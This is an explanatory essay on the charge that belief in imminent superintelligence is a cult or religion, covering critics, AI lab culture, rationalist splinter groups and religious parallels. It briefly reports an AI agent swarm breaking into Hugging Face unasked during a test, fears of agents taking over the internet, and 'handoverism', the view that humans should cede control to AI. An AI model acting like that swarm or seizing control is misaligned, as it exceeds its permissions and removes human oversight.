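# The "cult of AI" argument: whether belief in imminent superintelligence is quasi-religious, and what is at risk when economies and democracies act on it

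## The charge that belief in superintelligence is a cult

The "cult of AI" argument is a criticism of people who expect artificial intelligence to overtake human beings within a few years. Critics say that this expectation works like a religious faith, that it has moved from the fringes of the technology industry to the top, and that investors and governments are staking money and public institutions on it. Nathalie Maréchal, who directs policy work at Northeastern University's Institute for Information, the Internet and Democracy, made the charge in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 17 September 2026. She asked why people are "betting the economy and the future of democracy on cult-like beliefs".

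She says believers expect the industry to create machines that are sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful. Because these machines would solve every human problem, believers see building them as fast as possible, whatever resources it takes, as a moral duty and, she adds, the investment opportunity of a lifetime. She also says they think such machines may count morally as people, and that they hope to upload their own minds and merge with the machines into "posthumans" who will succeed *Homo sapiens*. She calls these beliefs "bonkers" and groups them under TESCREAL, an acronym that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for seven linked ideologies.

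She worries about how far the milder conclusions have spread. She writes that politicians and the press now treat it as settled that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and that society can only adapt to it, but find the stranger tenets behind those conclusions too embarrassing to discuss.

Maréchal's main example is Elon Musk. His company SpaceX went public in June with a pitch that relied heavily on superhuman AI, and he told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity together within five years. She sees "billionaire believers" around him carrying out a "coup from above", a phrase she takes from Shoshana Zuboff. She says they want to replace human labour and judgment with machines, and democracy with rule by a few rich men. Like others, she calls this technofascism. She had named more of them in May in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line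 of Fascism vs. Democracy* (Maréchal, 2026), which listed ten industry leaders as enthusiastic supporters of Donald Trump's authoritarian project, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel. She partly exempted Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. However, the list is based on politics, and she does not show that each of the ten expects superintelligence.

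The worldview Maréchal attacks combines the cult with the Dark Enlightenment, a neo-reactionary school of thought whose best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin. Annahar's *The Dark Enlightenments* (2026), an article on Arnaud Miranda's book about the school, sums up its programme as rule by corporate states, algorithms and technological power in place of political participation. Maréchal links the two by what their followers are willing to sacrifice. She argues that people who see AGI as an ethical duty accept present harms as collateral damage, and that Dark Enlightenment followers dismiss worries about civil rights as "woke AI". A person can hold either view without the other, and believing a forecast about machines is not in itself a reason to give up on elections.

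Her September essay is mainly a call to notice the "red flags" and push back. In May she had asked people who work on policy to practise what Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, calls technological pragmatism, which means looking at how a technology actually works and fails, and at who shapes it. She also wanted them to stop weighing proposals as if the politics around them were normal. For example, she would debate age checks on social media in other times, but rejects them under a government that she expects to use the data against its opponents. She traces the billionaires' power to weak regulation of commercial surveillance, monopolies that nobody broke up, and low taxes on the very rich. One could accept or reject all of this without any view on whether superintelligence is near. Her disagreement with the forecast itself is clearer in the notes to *Engineering Dystopia*,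 a November episode of the podcast Let's Talk About Sects, which describe contesting the idea that such AI is inevitable as a core part of her work.

### AGI, superintelligence and the people who argue about them

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary widely, and estimates of how near it is vary with them. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute to halt the development of superintelligence, described there as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Maréchal's definition adds sentience, omniscience and omnipotence. So someone could expect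 superintelligence as the petition describes it within ten years and still agree with Maréchal that her version is silly. Trump uses the word even more loosely, for AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Most people in the argument hold one of three positions. Boosters expect transformative AI soon and want companies to build it quickly. Risk advocates, whom critics often call "doomers", also expect very capable AI but want strong precautions or a slowdown. Sceptics doubt that AGI is near or that the concept is sound. Maréchal, a sceptic, broadly agrees with the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the tools sold as AI are normal technologies. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan is also a sceptic. In an interview for the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction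 term" that is harmless as a topic for cafés but very harmful once it dominates public debate.

Boosters and risk advocates share a forecast but draw opposite policies from it. Maréchal, relying on news reports, describes the 2026 American primary elections as a proxy war between two camps. One camp is made up of accelerationists allied with Trump, whose creed calls for deregulation and massive investment in AGI. The other is made up of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, who fear that AI could end humanity and who fund think tanks and advocacy groups. Maréchal sees the camps as rival wings of one belief, but a legislator considering a safety bill has to treat them as opponents.

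The cult charge does not fit everyone who takes AGI seriously. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. But in his conversation with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he compares the risk of human extinction by AI to the risk of aliens landing tomorrow.

### Autumn 2026

Maréchal's essay came out nine days after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and put extinction in the headlines. On 8 September he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His most widely repeated claim, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, was that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly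 agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Both men said that current models pose no such threat. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he left before any of his equity vested and that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared what the race would do to the company. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed him the same day, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Later in the autumn Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that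 "Superintelligence is arriving", and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's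 3 steps to pace AI development* adds a condition he considers very important, that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel from November, calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He is hard to place because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and runs one of the leading companies, yet wants the field to slow down. He says people have accused him of both hype and "doomerism". Alberto found some readers who took the September essay for marketing ahead of a share sale and others who thought it did not go nearly far enough.

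### The argument in five steps

Writers who call belief in superintelligence a cult usually make several claims at once. Set out in order, they are these:

1. The belief resembles religion.
2. The resemblance is a reason to distrust the belief.
3. The belief is poorly supported.
4. The belief drives large economic and political decisions.
5. Those decisions do serious harm if the belief is wrong.

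Each can hold or fail separately, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Comparing belief in superintelligence to religion describes the belief without showing that its forecasts are wrong. In Programmable Mutter's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares believers to alchemists, who also promised endless life and riches, and on whom the emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* criticizes prophets of both doom and utopia for crediting technology with "almost divine agency".

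Critics need a further argument to get from a resemblance to religion to distrust, and they do not all make the same one. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) advises policymakers to treat people with apocalyptic beliefs about AI like religious groups that weigh in on public questions, listening to them without letting them dominate. This advice concerns how much influence a group should have in a democracy, and it might be right even if the group's forecasts were sound. Maréchal mainly criticizes billionaires who want to build superintelligence, whereas the Canopy Forum paper warns that people who fear it will capture the regulators. The same accusation can thus be used against opposite policies, and a critic who has shown that it fits boosters has not yet shown anything about risk advocates.

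Whether the belief is poorly supported depends on which of at least two claims is meant. The imminence claim is that AGI or superintelligence will arrive within a few years. The inevitability claim is that it will arrive whatever the public or governments decide. Wang holds something close to the imminence claim but has urged the industry to rethink the inevitability claim, and anyone who campaigns for a ban must think a ban could work. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak urges policymakers to drop the whole "unscientific discourse" about AGI, arguing that technology executives' claims follow their financial interests. The forecast still needs to be checked, because executives who stand to profit from it may be right.

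The argument also makes a causal claim, that belief in superintelligence drives investment and policy. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of AGI as a central part of the sales pitch to investors, and Farrell says that the Biden administration bet national security on AGI arriving soon. Scherer writes in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that policymakers of all parties act on the assumption that AI will remake society, and that those who complain about its effects "are critics, not skeptics". But powerful people can hold a belief and act for other reasons. Maréchal concedes that economic interest is the simplest explanation for the technology executives' closeness to Trump, though she thinks it is incomplete without the ideology.

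The last step applies only if the belief is false, and some of the harms that critics describe do not fit that condition. Scherer's does, because if the transformation fails to come, the expectation of it will have inflated a very large speculative bubble. Maréchal's gravest fear is about what will happen to ordinary people once the owners of capital no longer need their labour, and that danger arises only if the machines can do the work. Other harms on her list, such as the dismantling of public institutions, come from the pursuit itself, whether or not the belief is true. Risk advocates warn about what happens if the belief is right and governments ignore it.

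The charge may therefore not need its religious part. A weakly supported forecast that moves trillions of dollars and does damage when it fails would be a scandal even if none of its believers had ever hoped to upload a mind. If the forecast is well supported, its influence over governments is not grounds for complaint, however religious its believers sound.

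## What makes a belief religious or a group a cult, and whether AI communities qualify

Critics of AGI belief use "religion", "apocalypse", "cult" and "conspiracy theory" almost interchangeably, but these are separate accusations. Calling a belief a religion is a claim about what its holders worship or hold sacred. Calling a movement apocalyptic, or millenarian, means that its members expect a particular kind of future. "Cult" mostly concerns how a group treats its members, while "conspiracy theory" concerns claims of hidden plots and how believers respond to contrary evidence. Most AI communities fit one of these descriptions but not the others.

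### Religion

The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. By that definition, expecting a company to build superintelligence out of chips and electricity is not religious, because it involves nothing supernatural. Other scholars follow the sociologist Émile Durkheim and look at what a belief does for people. They ask whether it sets some things apart as sacred, binds its holders into a moral community and gives their lives a purpose. Belief in AGI can pass that test, but so can nationalism and, on a generous reading, supporting a football club.

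Scholars of religion who write about AI tend to use the wider definition. The Social Science Research Council's *Digital intervention*, an essay by J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, argues that the line between secular and sacred shifts with time and place. It borrows the term "AI secular religion" from Suzanne van Geuns, who uses it for cases where people "assign miracles to a coming age". Scott and Klassen want to draw attention to the power, labour and water that talk of a robot God can hide. They have good reason to study the industry this way, but "religion" then means less than most readers will assume. They end with a forecast of their own, that most new technologies turn out to be "neither everything nor nothing".

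Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future as a church in California in the mid-2010s to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". It was a tax-exempt religious corporation, and he ran it without pay. He closed it in 2021 and gave its funds of about $170,000, a sum that had not changed since 2017, to the legal defence fund of the civil rights organisation NAACP. In 2023 he reopened it and claimed that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI. Some commentators suspected a parody or a tax dodge. If Levandowski meant what he said, Way of the Future is a religion, because it exists to worship something, even if that would be a machine. It is a poor candidate for a cult, because a leader who takes no pay and gives the church's money away does not look like someone exploiting his followers.

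People who treat chatbots as spiritual beings are a different case. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, analyse two long exchanges between Shanahan and Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot from Anthropic. In one, Shanahan set up the fiction of an all-powerful computer and invoked Maitreya, the future Buddha. He used made-up computer commands and stage whispers to steer the model into producing a speech in which Maitreya announces a new age. Shanahan and Singler trace the imagery to sacred texts, new religious movements, science fiction and online communities, and they suggest thinking of the model as playing a character. They also point out that the software did no computing between turns, so a line such as "I often think about human history" could not describe continuous thought.

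A user who took such a speech as revelation would hold a religious belief in Tylor's sense. But the belief would be about a product already on sale, and it would not commit the user to any view about when AGI will arrive. Someone can also forecast AGI by 2030 without believing that the machine will have a spirit.

### Millenarian movements

Scholars of new religions distinguish millennialism, in which believers usually expect a better age to arrive peacefully, from millenarianism, in which they expect upheaval first. Thelot (2026) uses this distinction in *The AI Apocalypse* and finds six stages in most millenarian stories: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue, and a utopia. In the AI version, the corrupt present is the flawed state of human bodies and minds, and the prophecy is that AI will free people from them. The trials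 are job losses and social turmoil before superintelligence arrives. Humanity's survival is then at stake because a misaligned system, one that does not share human values, could end it. The researchers who solve that problem are the rescuers, and an age of abundance follows.

The fit is neat partly because Thelot assembles the story from two camps. Boosters supply most of the prophecy and the utopia, and risk advocates supply most of the extinction. Some people believe the whole sequence, and Amodei, who hopes for cures and fears catastrophe, comes close. Others believe only part of it, such as risk advocates who expect AI to kill everyone and so foresee no utopia, or boosters who dismiss extinction, the story's climax.

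The stages are also loose enough to fit true stories. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course to hit Earth, their account would include most of the same stages, and people would be wise to listen to them.

The historian Norman Cohn set a stricter test in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, his book on the apocalyptic sects of medieval Europe. He counted a movement as millenarian if it expected a salvation with five marks:

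- It is collective, so the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- It is earthly, and happens in this world instead of in heaven.
- It is imminent, and will come both soon and suddenly.
- It is total, and will make life perfect where earlier changes only improved it.
- It is miraculous, because supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

The more extravagant boosters' predictions clearly meet Cohn's earthly, imminent and total criteria. They only partly meet the collective criterion, because they promise abundance to everybody and not only to believers. They fail the miraculous criterion unless a very capable machine counts as a supernatural agency, and the people building it do not think it does. Risk advocates are harder to classify because Cohn was describing salvation and they mostly describe ruin. If the test allows collective destruction in place of collective salvation, their forecast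 is also collective, earthly, imminent and total.

A movement can have four of the five marks even when its central fear is entirely reasonable, as the campaign for nuclear disarmament did. Its members warned of a war that could start any day and destroy civilisation. That threat was collective, earthly, imminent and total, but not supernatural. Climate activism fits less well, because warming builds up over decades and most activists expect grave damage rather than the end of everything, though its most apocalyptic wing comes closer.

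The comparison with disarmers and climate activists helps risk advocates more than boosters. Those movements mostly promised that life would go on if people acted, not that disease, labour and death would end. A risk advocate who asks only that companies not build superintelligence resembles them. A booster who expects a machine to perfect human life is closer to what Cohn described.

### Cults and conspiracy theories

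Scholars of religion mostly avoid the word "cult" because in everyday use it is pejorative and suggests brainwashing, fraud and mass suicide. People have applied it to many small groups that were objectionable mainly for being new and odd. The alternative term, "new religious movement", leaves open what a group does. It is less useful for AI communities, though, because it assumes that the movement is religious, and because critics who say "cult" are usually making an accusation. The fair response is to ask what conduct they mean and then check whether it occurs.

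The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offers the best-known list. He interviewed people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China and identified eight features of the settings where it took place. The group controls what members hear and say (milieu control). Its leaders stage experiences that seem to reveal a higher purpose. It demands purity, extracts confessions, and treats its doctrine as both sacred and scientific. It uses jargon that shuts down thinking. Members are expected to trust the doctrine over their own experience when the two conflict. The group also claims the right to decide who deserves to exist.

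Many groups have one or two of these traits, but few have all of them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults, call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four, and then fail to distinguish it from a group that has them all. He thought the rationalists obviously had one trait, a set of strongly held beliefs at odds with the society around them. Early abolitionists had that trait too. The belief that AI might kill everyone is also less eccentric than it sounds, at least among people who work on AI. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that in a survey of thousands of researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 to 10%.

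The conspiracy charge comes from Heaven's (2025) MIT Technology Review article, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. Heaven argues that a smarter-than-human machine able to do everything "is not a technology" but a dream "unmoored from reality", and that once readers see this, the other parallels with conspiracy thinking "start to leap out". He starts from the claim that AGI is a myth, so the parallels will not persuade anyone who thinks it is a hard but coherent engineering goal.

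A conspiracy theory, in the ordinary sense, explains events by the secret plotting of powerful people. Belief in AGI does not fit, because the powerful people involved announce their plans at conferences and in share offerings. Heaven's comparison works better as a point about evidence. Conspiracy theories survive because believers can adapt them to any fact, and the definition of AGI can also be adapted. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* contrasts three versions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", Zuckerberg says he has no pithy definition, and a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used the test of whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Anyone who switches between these never has to admit a mistake. But a believer can also pick one and keep to it, and the profit figure could be checked against a company's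 accounts. Musk's five-year forecast at least has a date by which it can be judged.

### Laboratory staff

The evidence that AI laboratories are cult-like starts with Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, who led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, according to Tech Policy Press. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that he also commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire at a retreat for the company's leaders. These were rituals, and he was senior enough for them to matter. Still, sales teams chant too, and burning wooden figures is a familiar practice in northern California. The rituals are good evidence about Sutskever and the mood around him, but they are weak evidence about thousands of engineers and do not show that anyone suffered for declining to join in.

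A more serious sign is the view, which critics call "handoverism", that people should let AI systems take charge. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the dispute. In it, the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes the view as "handing over control to an AI God" and adds that some people who build AI feel helpless and want an outside force to stop them. Axios had reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in that report mostly means OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so the report's description of Anthropic may not be neutral. Even if handing over control is a doctrine, prominent staff are free to reject it in public. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, disavows it,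 and Boaz Barak of OpenAI argues for using AI to monitor AI so that humans stay in control.

The evidence on whether AI companies control their employees' speech is mixed. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* says current laboratory employees tend not to give interviews about extinction because their employers discourage it. He attributes this mainly to cultural pressure and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. This is a mild form of milieu control, but it is unusual for a doomsday sect because it discourages members from talking about doom. It also did not stop 1,224 employees of leading AI companies from signing a letter in July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

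People also leave AI companies. Noahpinion lists Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and others who did something similar before Coxon. Robert O'Callahan has since resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast.

Companies have put some obstacles in the way of critics. In a statement on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a page run by the head of the LessWrong website, Anthropic acknowledged that its severance agreements used to include non-disparagement terms by default. It said it was removing them, would not enforce them against people with safety concerns, and had never put anyone's vested equity at risk for criticism. Such terms are common in ordinary companies and far from what Lifton described.

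However, the resignations are weaker evidence against the cult comparison than they seem. People who escape a cult usually stop believing in it, but Kokotajlo, O'Callahan and Coxon left because they took the power of AI more seriously than they thought their employers did. Their resignations show that staff can walk out and criticise the company on national news the next day. They don't show that the belief itself is held lightly, because all three still held it after they left.

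Someone who worries about AI risk can make the cult charge more forcefully than a sceptic can. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, imagines a person who thinks superintelligence may be less than three years away and powerful enough to destroy the world. This person then notices that people at the laboratories sincerely believe the same thing and are building superintelligence at full speed. Buterin writes that the natural reaction is to ask whether this is "some kind of death cult". Maréchal accuses AI leaders of believing a fantasy, whereas Buterin worries that they may be right and are carrying on regardless. The label would then describe their conduct, and evidence that the forecast is sound would strengthen the charge.

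### The rationalist community

The rationalist community, which grew up around the Sequences, a series of blog posts by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think better, has produced the clearest cases of real cults, or something close to them. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people from or near these groups. Brennan's membership in the community brought unusual candour, but it also means that the main account of the community's failures comes from an insider.

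The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Members stabbed their landlord with a sword, and Maximilian Snyder, a member of the group, allegedly murdered him later, before he could testify. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, also reports a gun battle in Vermont that killed a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian, and the shooting of another member's parents in their Pennsylvania home.

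Two other groups did harm without killing anyone. Leverage Research, which tried to build a complete theory of psychology, had its staff sit through hours of "debugging" and report what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Staff worked, lived, had therapy and dated within the organisation, and its research groups kept secrets from each other. Some staff came to believe that demons could pass between minds. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, taught that outsiders acted only from hidden selfish motives. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to persuade the objector. The confessions, the secrecy and the placing of doctrine above experience fit Lifton's account.

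Brennan's explanation begins with the Sequences, which imply that an art of thinking will solve readers' problems and admit them to the small elite shaping humanity's future. No such art exists, and the promise appeals most to people in trouble, who are also the least able to leave a bad group. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from a belief, and they distrust ordinary experts. Someone who has given up on those experts but cannot do better alone may look for a guru. A group that is also isolated and holds ten-hour conversations about its members' motives can lose touch with everyone who might tell it that it has gone wrong.

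Belief in AI catastrophe makes nursing or writing novels look pointless, and since most people cannot get a job in AI safety, some attach themselves to any project that seems to help. The belief also makes them feel important. One interviewee who knew the Zizian scene described it as a story "in which they matter" and in which doing weird things was justified.

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as rationalisations for coercion, but most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs were the core of the problem. The Zizians had argued for years for a version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, under which one should always escalate when threatened. Snyder seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog, so milieu control can hardly explain what he allegedly did. His case is the best evidence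 for critics who think the ideas are dangerous in themselves. But the idea that mattered here was a rule about responding to threats. A person can expect AGI next year without accepting that rule, and nearly everyone who expects it has never heard of the rule.

Nobody has counted similar groups in comparable subcultures, so half a dozen could be a lot or about average, and it is unclear how far they reflect on the wider community. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. According to Brennan, groups within the community tended to stay healthy when they had to deal with the outside world, by learning to program or writing for publication. Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists, mostly taught people to drive and to find jobs. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning,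 tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not help.

Yudkowsky makes an unlikely cult leader. According to Brennan, he has kept his distance from community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. His 2007 post "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" warned that any group with a noble aim tends to become cultish unless it keeps working against this. The warning is to his credit, but it did not protect everyone in the community shaped by his writing, where Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians later emerged.

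Violence connected with fear of AI has also come from the fringe of the activist movement. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in the AI world quickly condemned it too, while strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered. Most risk advocates, whatever their faults, do not claim a right to decide who lives.

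The dispute over "SURA" in autumn 2026 is a good test of whether members can disagree. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists revere, coined the acronym, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to describe the view that AI companies and their worried employees should stop, whatever their competitors do. He opposed this view. He would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he wants the more safety-minded companies to lead, so that they can use their head start to make AI safe.

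Zvi answered that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and that many of Alexander's arguments fell below the standards he would apply to himself. A day later the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving posted a rebuttal on LessWrong, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause and ignored a better one, in which a company stops training and starts again if nobody follows. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) complained that people in her circle had a sophisticated fear of regulating AI too much. Irving's post scored 438 in readers' votes and Grace's 398, so the forum was hardly punishing dissent.

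Buterin joined the debate at the end of November. He had counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager, and he called the plan "the exact opposite" of the morality he had learned from him. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, expressed a "deep distaste" for Alexander's position but said that the strongest argument should win, not the loudest, and that Alexander owed him no reply. Zvi and Alexander even disagreed about what the orthodoxy was, which is unusual in a group with a central religious authority. Alexander saw a consensus for SURA among rationalists, while Zvi thought that even a weak version was a minority view.

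The quarrel rules out a leader who controls what members may say. It is weaker evidence on whether the shared premise is open to challenge, because sects argue about strategy all the time and everyone in this quarrel thinks AI might kill us all. The spread of estimates is more informative on that point. Alexander puts his p(doom), his probability of an AI catastrophe, at 25%, while Zvi considers figures above 90% reasonable. When Alexander said that a really good version of his plan would work at least 90% of the time, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "extremely wild".

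Alexander also argues with people who reject the premise. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he answers four of the psychologist's arguments against superintelligence one by one. He is rude and calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable, but a closed group would instead have told its members not to read Pinker.

The community uses a lot of jargon, such as "lightcone" for the entire future of the observable universe and "alignment-pilled" for people who take AI safety seriously. Lifton objected to words that end a discussion, so his criticism doesn't apply to "SURA", which started one. Guilt is better evidence for the critics. Brennan urges rationalists not to treat people's lives as pointless if they can't work in AI safety, which suggests that some rationalists do.

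### Boosters

The cult criteria fit boosters worst, because boosters barely form a group. They are executives, investors and politicians who compete with each other, have no common leader and nobody to confess to, and can stop being boosters by changing their minds. They do share an expectation, and it is the most millenarian of the three. Thelot adds that its promise is less collective than it sounds, since only people with access to the right technology would get to upload their minds or leave the planet. The closest the boosters come to Lifton's sacred science is the inevitability claim, which shields the doctrine from argument, at least on policy.

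Buterin thinks the difference between boosters and people like Alexander is smaller than it looks. He compares Alexander's fallback plan with a crudely patriotic call to race ahead, and concludes that both amount to having the good side build dangerous AI first. He has a point about what happens if no pause comes, but Alexander would still take a pause if he could get one, which puts him on the opposite side from the boosters in most votes on AI policy.

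Judged as whole communities, with the small rationalist groups noted where they differ, the three come out like this:

| Criterion | Laboratory staff | Rationalist community | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion: belief in the supernatural | Unmet | Unmet; partly met at Leverage | Unmet |
| Religion: gives meaning, duty and fellowship | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Cohn: collective | Partly met | Met, for ruin more than salvation | Partly met |
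| Cohn: earthly | Met | Met | Met |
| Cohn: imminent | Met by many | Met by many | Met |
| Cohn: total | Met by many | Met | Met |
| Cohn: miraculous | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Lifton: control of what members hear and say | Partly met | Unmet; met at Leverage and Black Lotus | Unmet |
| Lifton: staged higher purpose | Partly met, in the Sutskever scenes | Unmet | Unmet |
| Lifton: demand for purity | Unmet | Partly met, as guilt about not helping | Unmet |
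| Lifton: confession | Unmet | Unmet; met at Leverage | Unmet |
| Lifton: doctrine beyond question | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met, in the inevitability claim |
| Lifton: jargon that stops thought | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Lifton: doctrine over experience | Unmet | Unmet; met at Leverage | Unmet |
| Lifton: deciding who may exist | Unmet | Unmet; partly met by the Zizians | Unmet |
| Conspiracy theory: a secret plot explains events | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
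| Conspiracy theory: belief bends to avoid refutation | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

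## Religious themes in ideas about superintelligence, and where they came from

People can hold ideas that came from a church without belonging to anything like one. A Vox article on the religious background of AI describes a hypothetical speaker who promises that in ten years sickness, ageing and death will be over, and everyone will have perfect knowledge and a home in the heavens. The speaker could be a preacher or an AI researcher. Writers on superintelligence have described their hopes and fears in enough detail to compare them with Christian doctrine point by point, and some points match more closely than others.

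### Four parallels

The most obvious parallel is between mind uploading and resurrection. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and simulates each layer, until the mind runs on a computer and the body is no longer needed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), has promised that "we will transcend our frail bodies with all their limitations" (quoted in an online guide by Globaia). Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to outgrow the human body, also pay to be frozen after death in the hope of being revived. The apostle Paul likewise told the Corinthians that the dead would rise in bodies that could not decay. But Paul expected God to raise the same person who had died, and a simulation of Moravec's patient might be only a copy.

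The singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, resembles the end of history in Christian belief. Like the Second Coming, it divides time in two and makes everything before it look like preparation. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He used the word "singularity" because he thought nobody could see past that point, whereas Christian teachers claim to know a good deal about what follows Christ's return. Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in 2045, is closer to them because he describes humans merging with machines and "waking up" the universe.

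Kurzweil compares advanced intelligence to God. He writes that evolution keeps producing more knowledge, intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that monotheists believe God has without limit, and so it moves towards God without ever arriving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more guarded. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he sorts possible machines into oracles, which answer questions, genies, which carry out commands, and sovereigns, which pursue goals on their own. The names come from religion and folklore, but he uses them to ask which kind people could most safely control. He worries most that a machine could be enormously powerful without being good, and most theologians would not call such a being God.

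The last parallel likens AI that shares human values to heaven and AI that doesn't to hell. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the good outcome, with most diseases cured and poverty greatly reduced. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) states the bad one. Amodei complains in his essay about people who discuss life after AGI as if they were prophets leading their followers to salvation.

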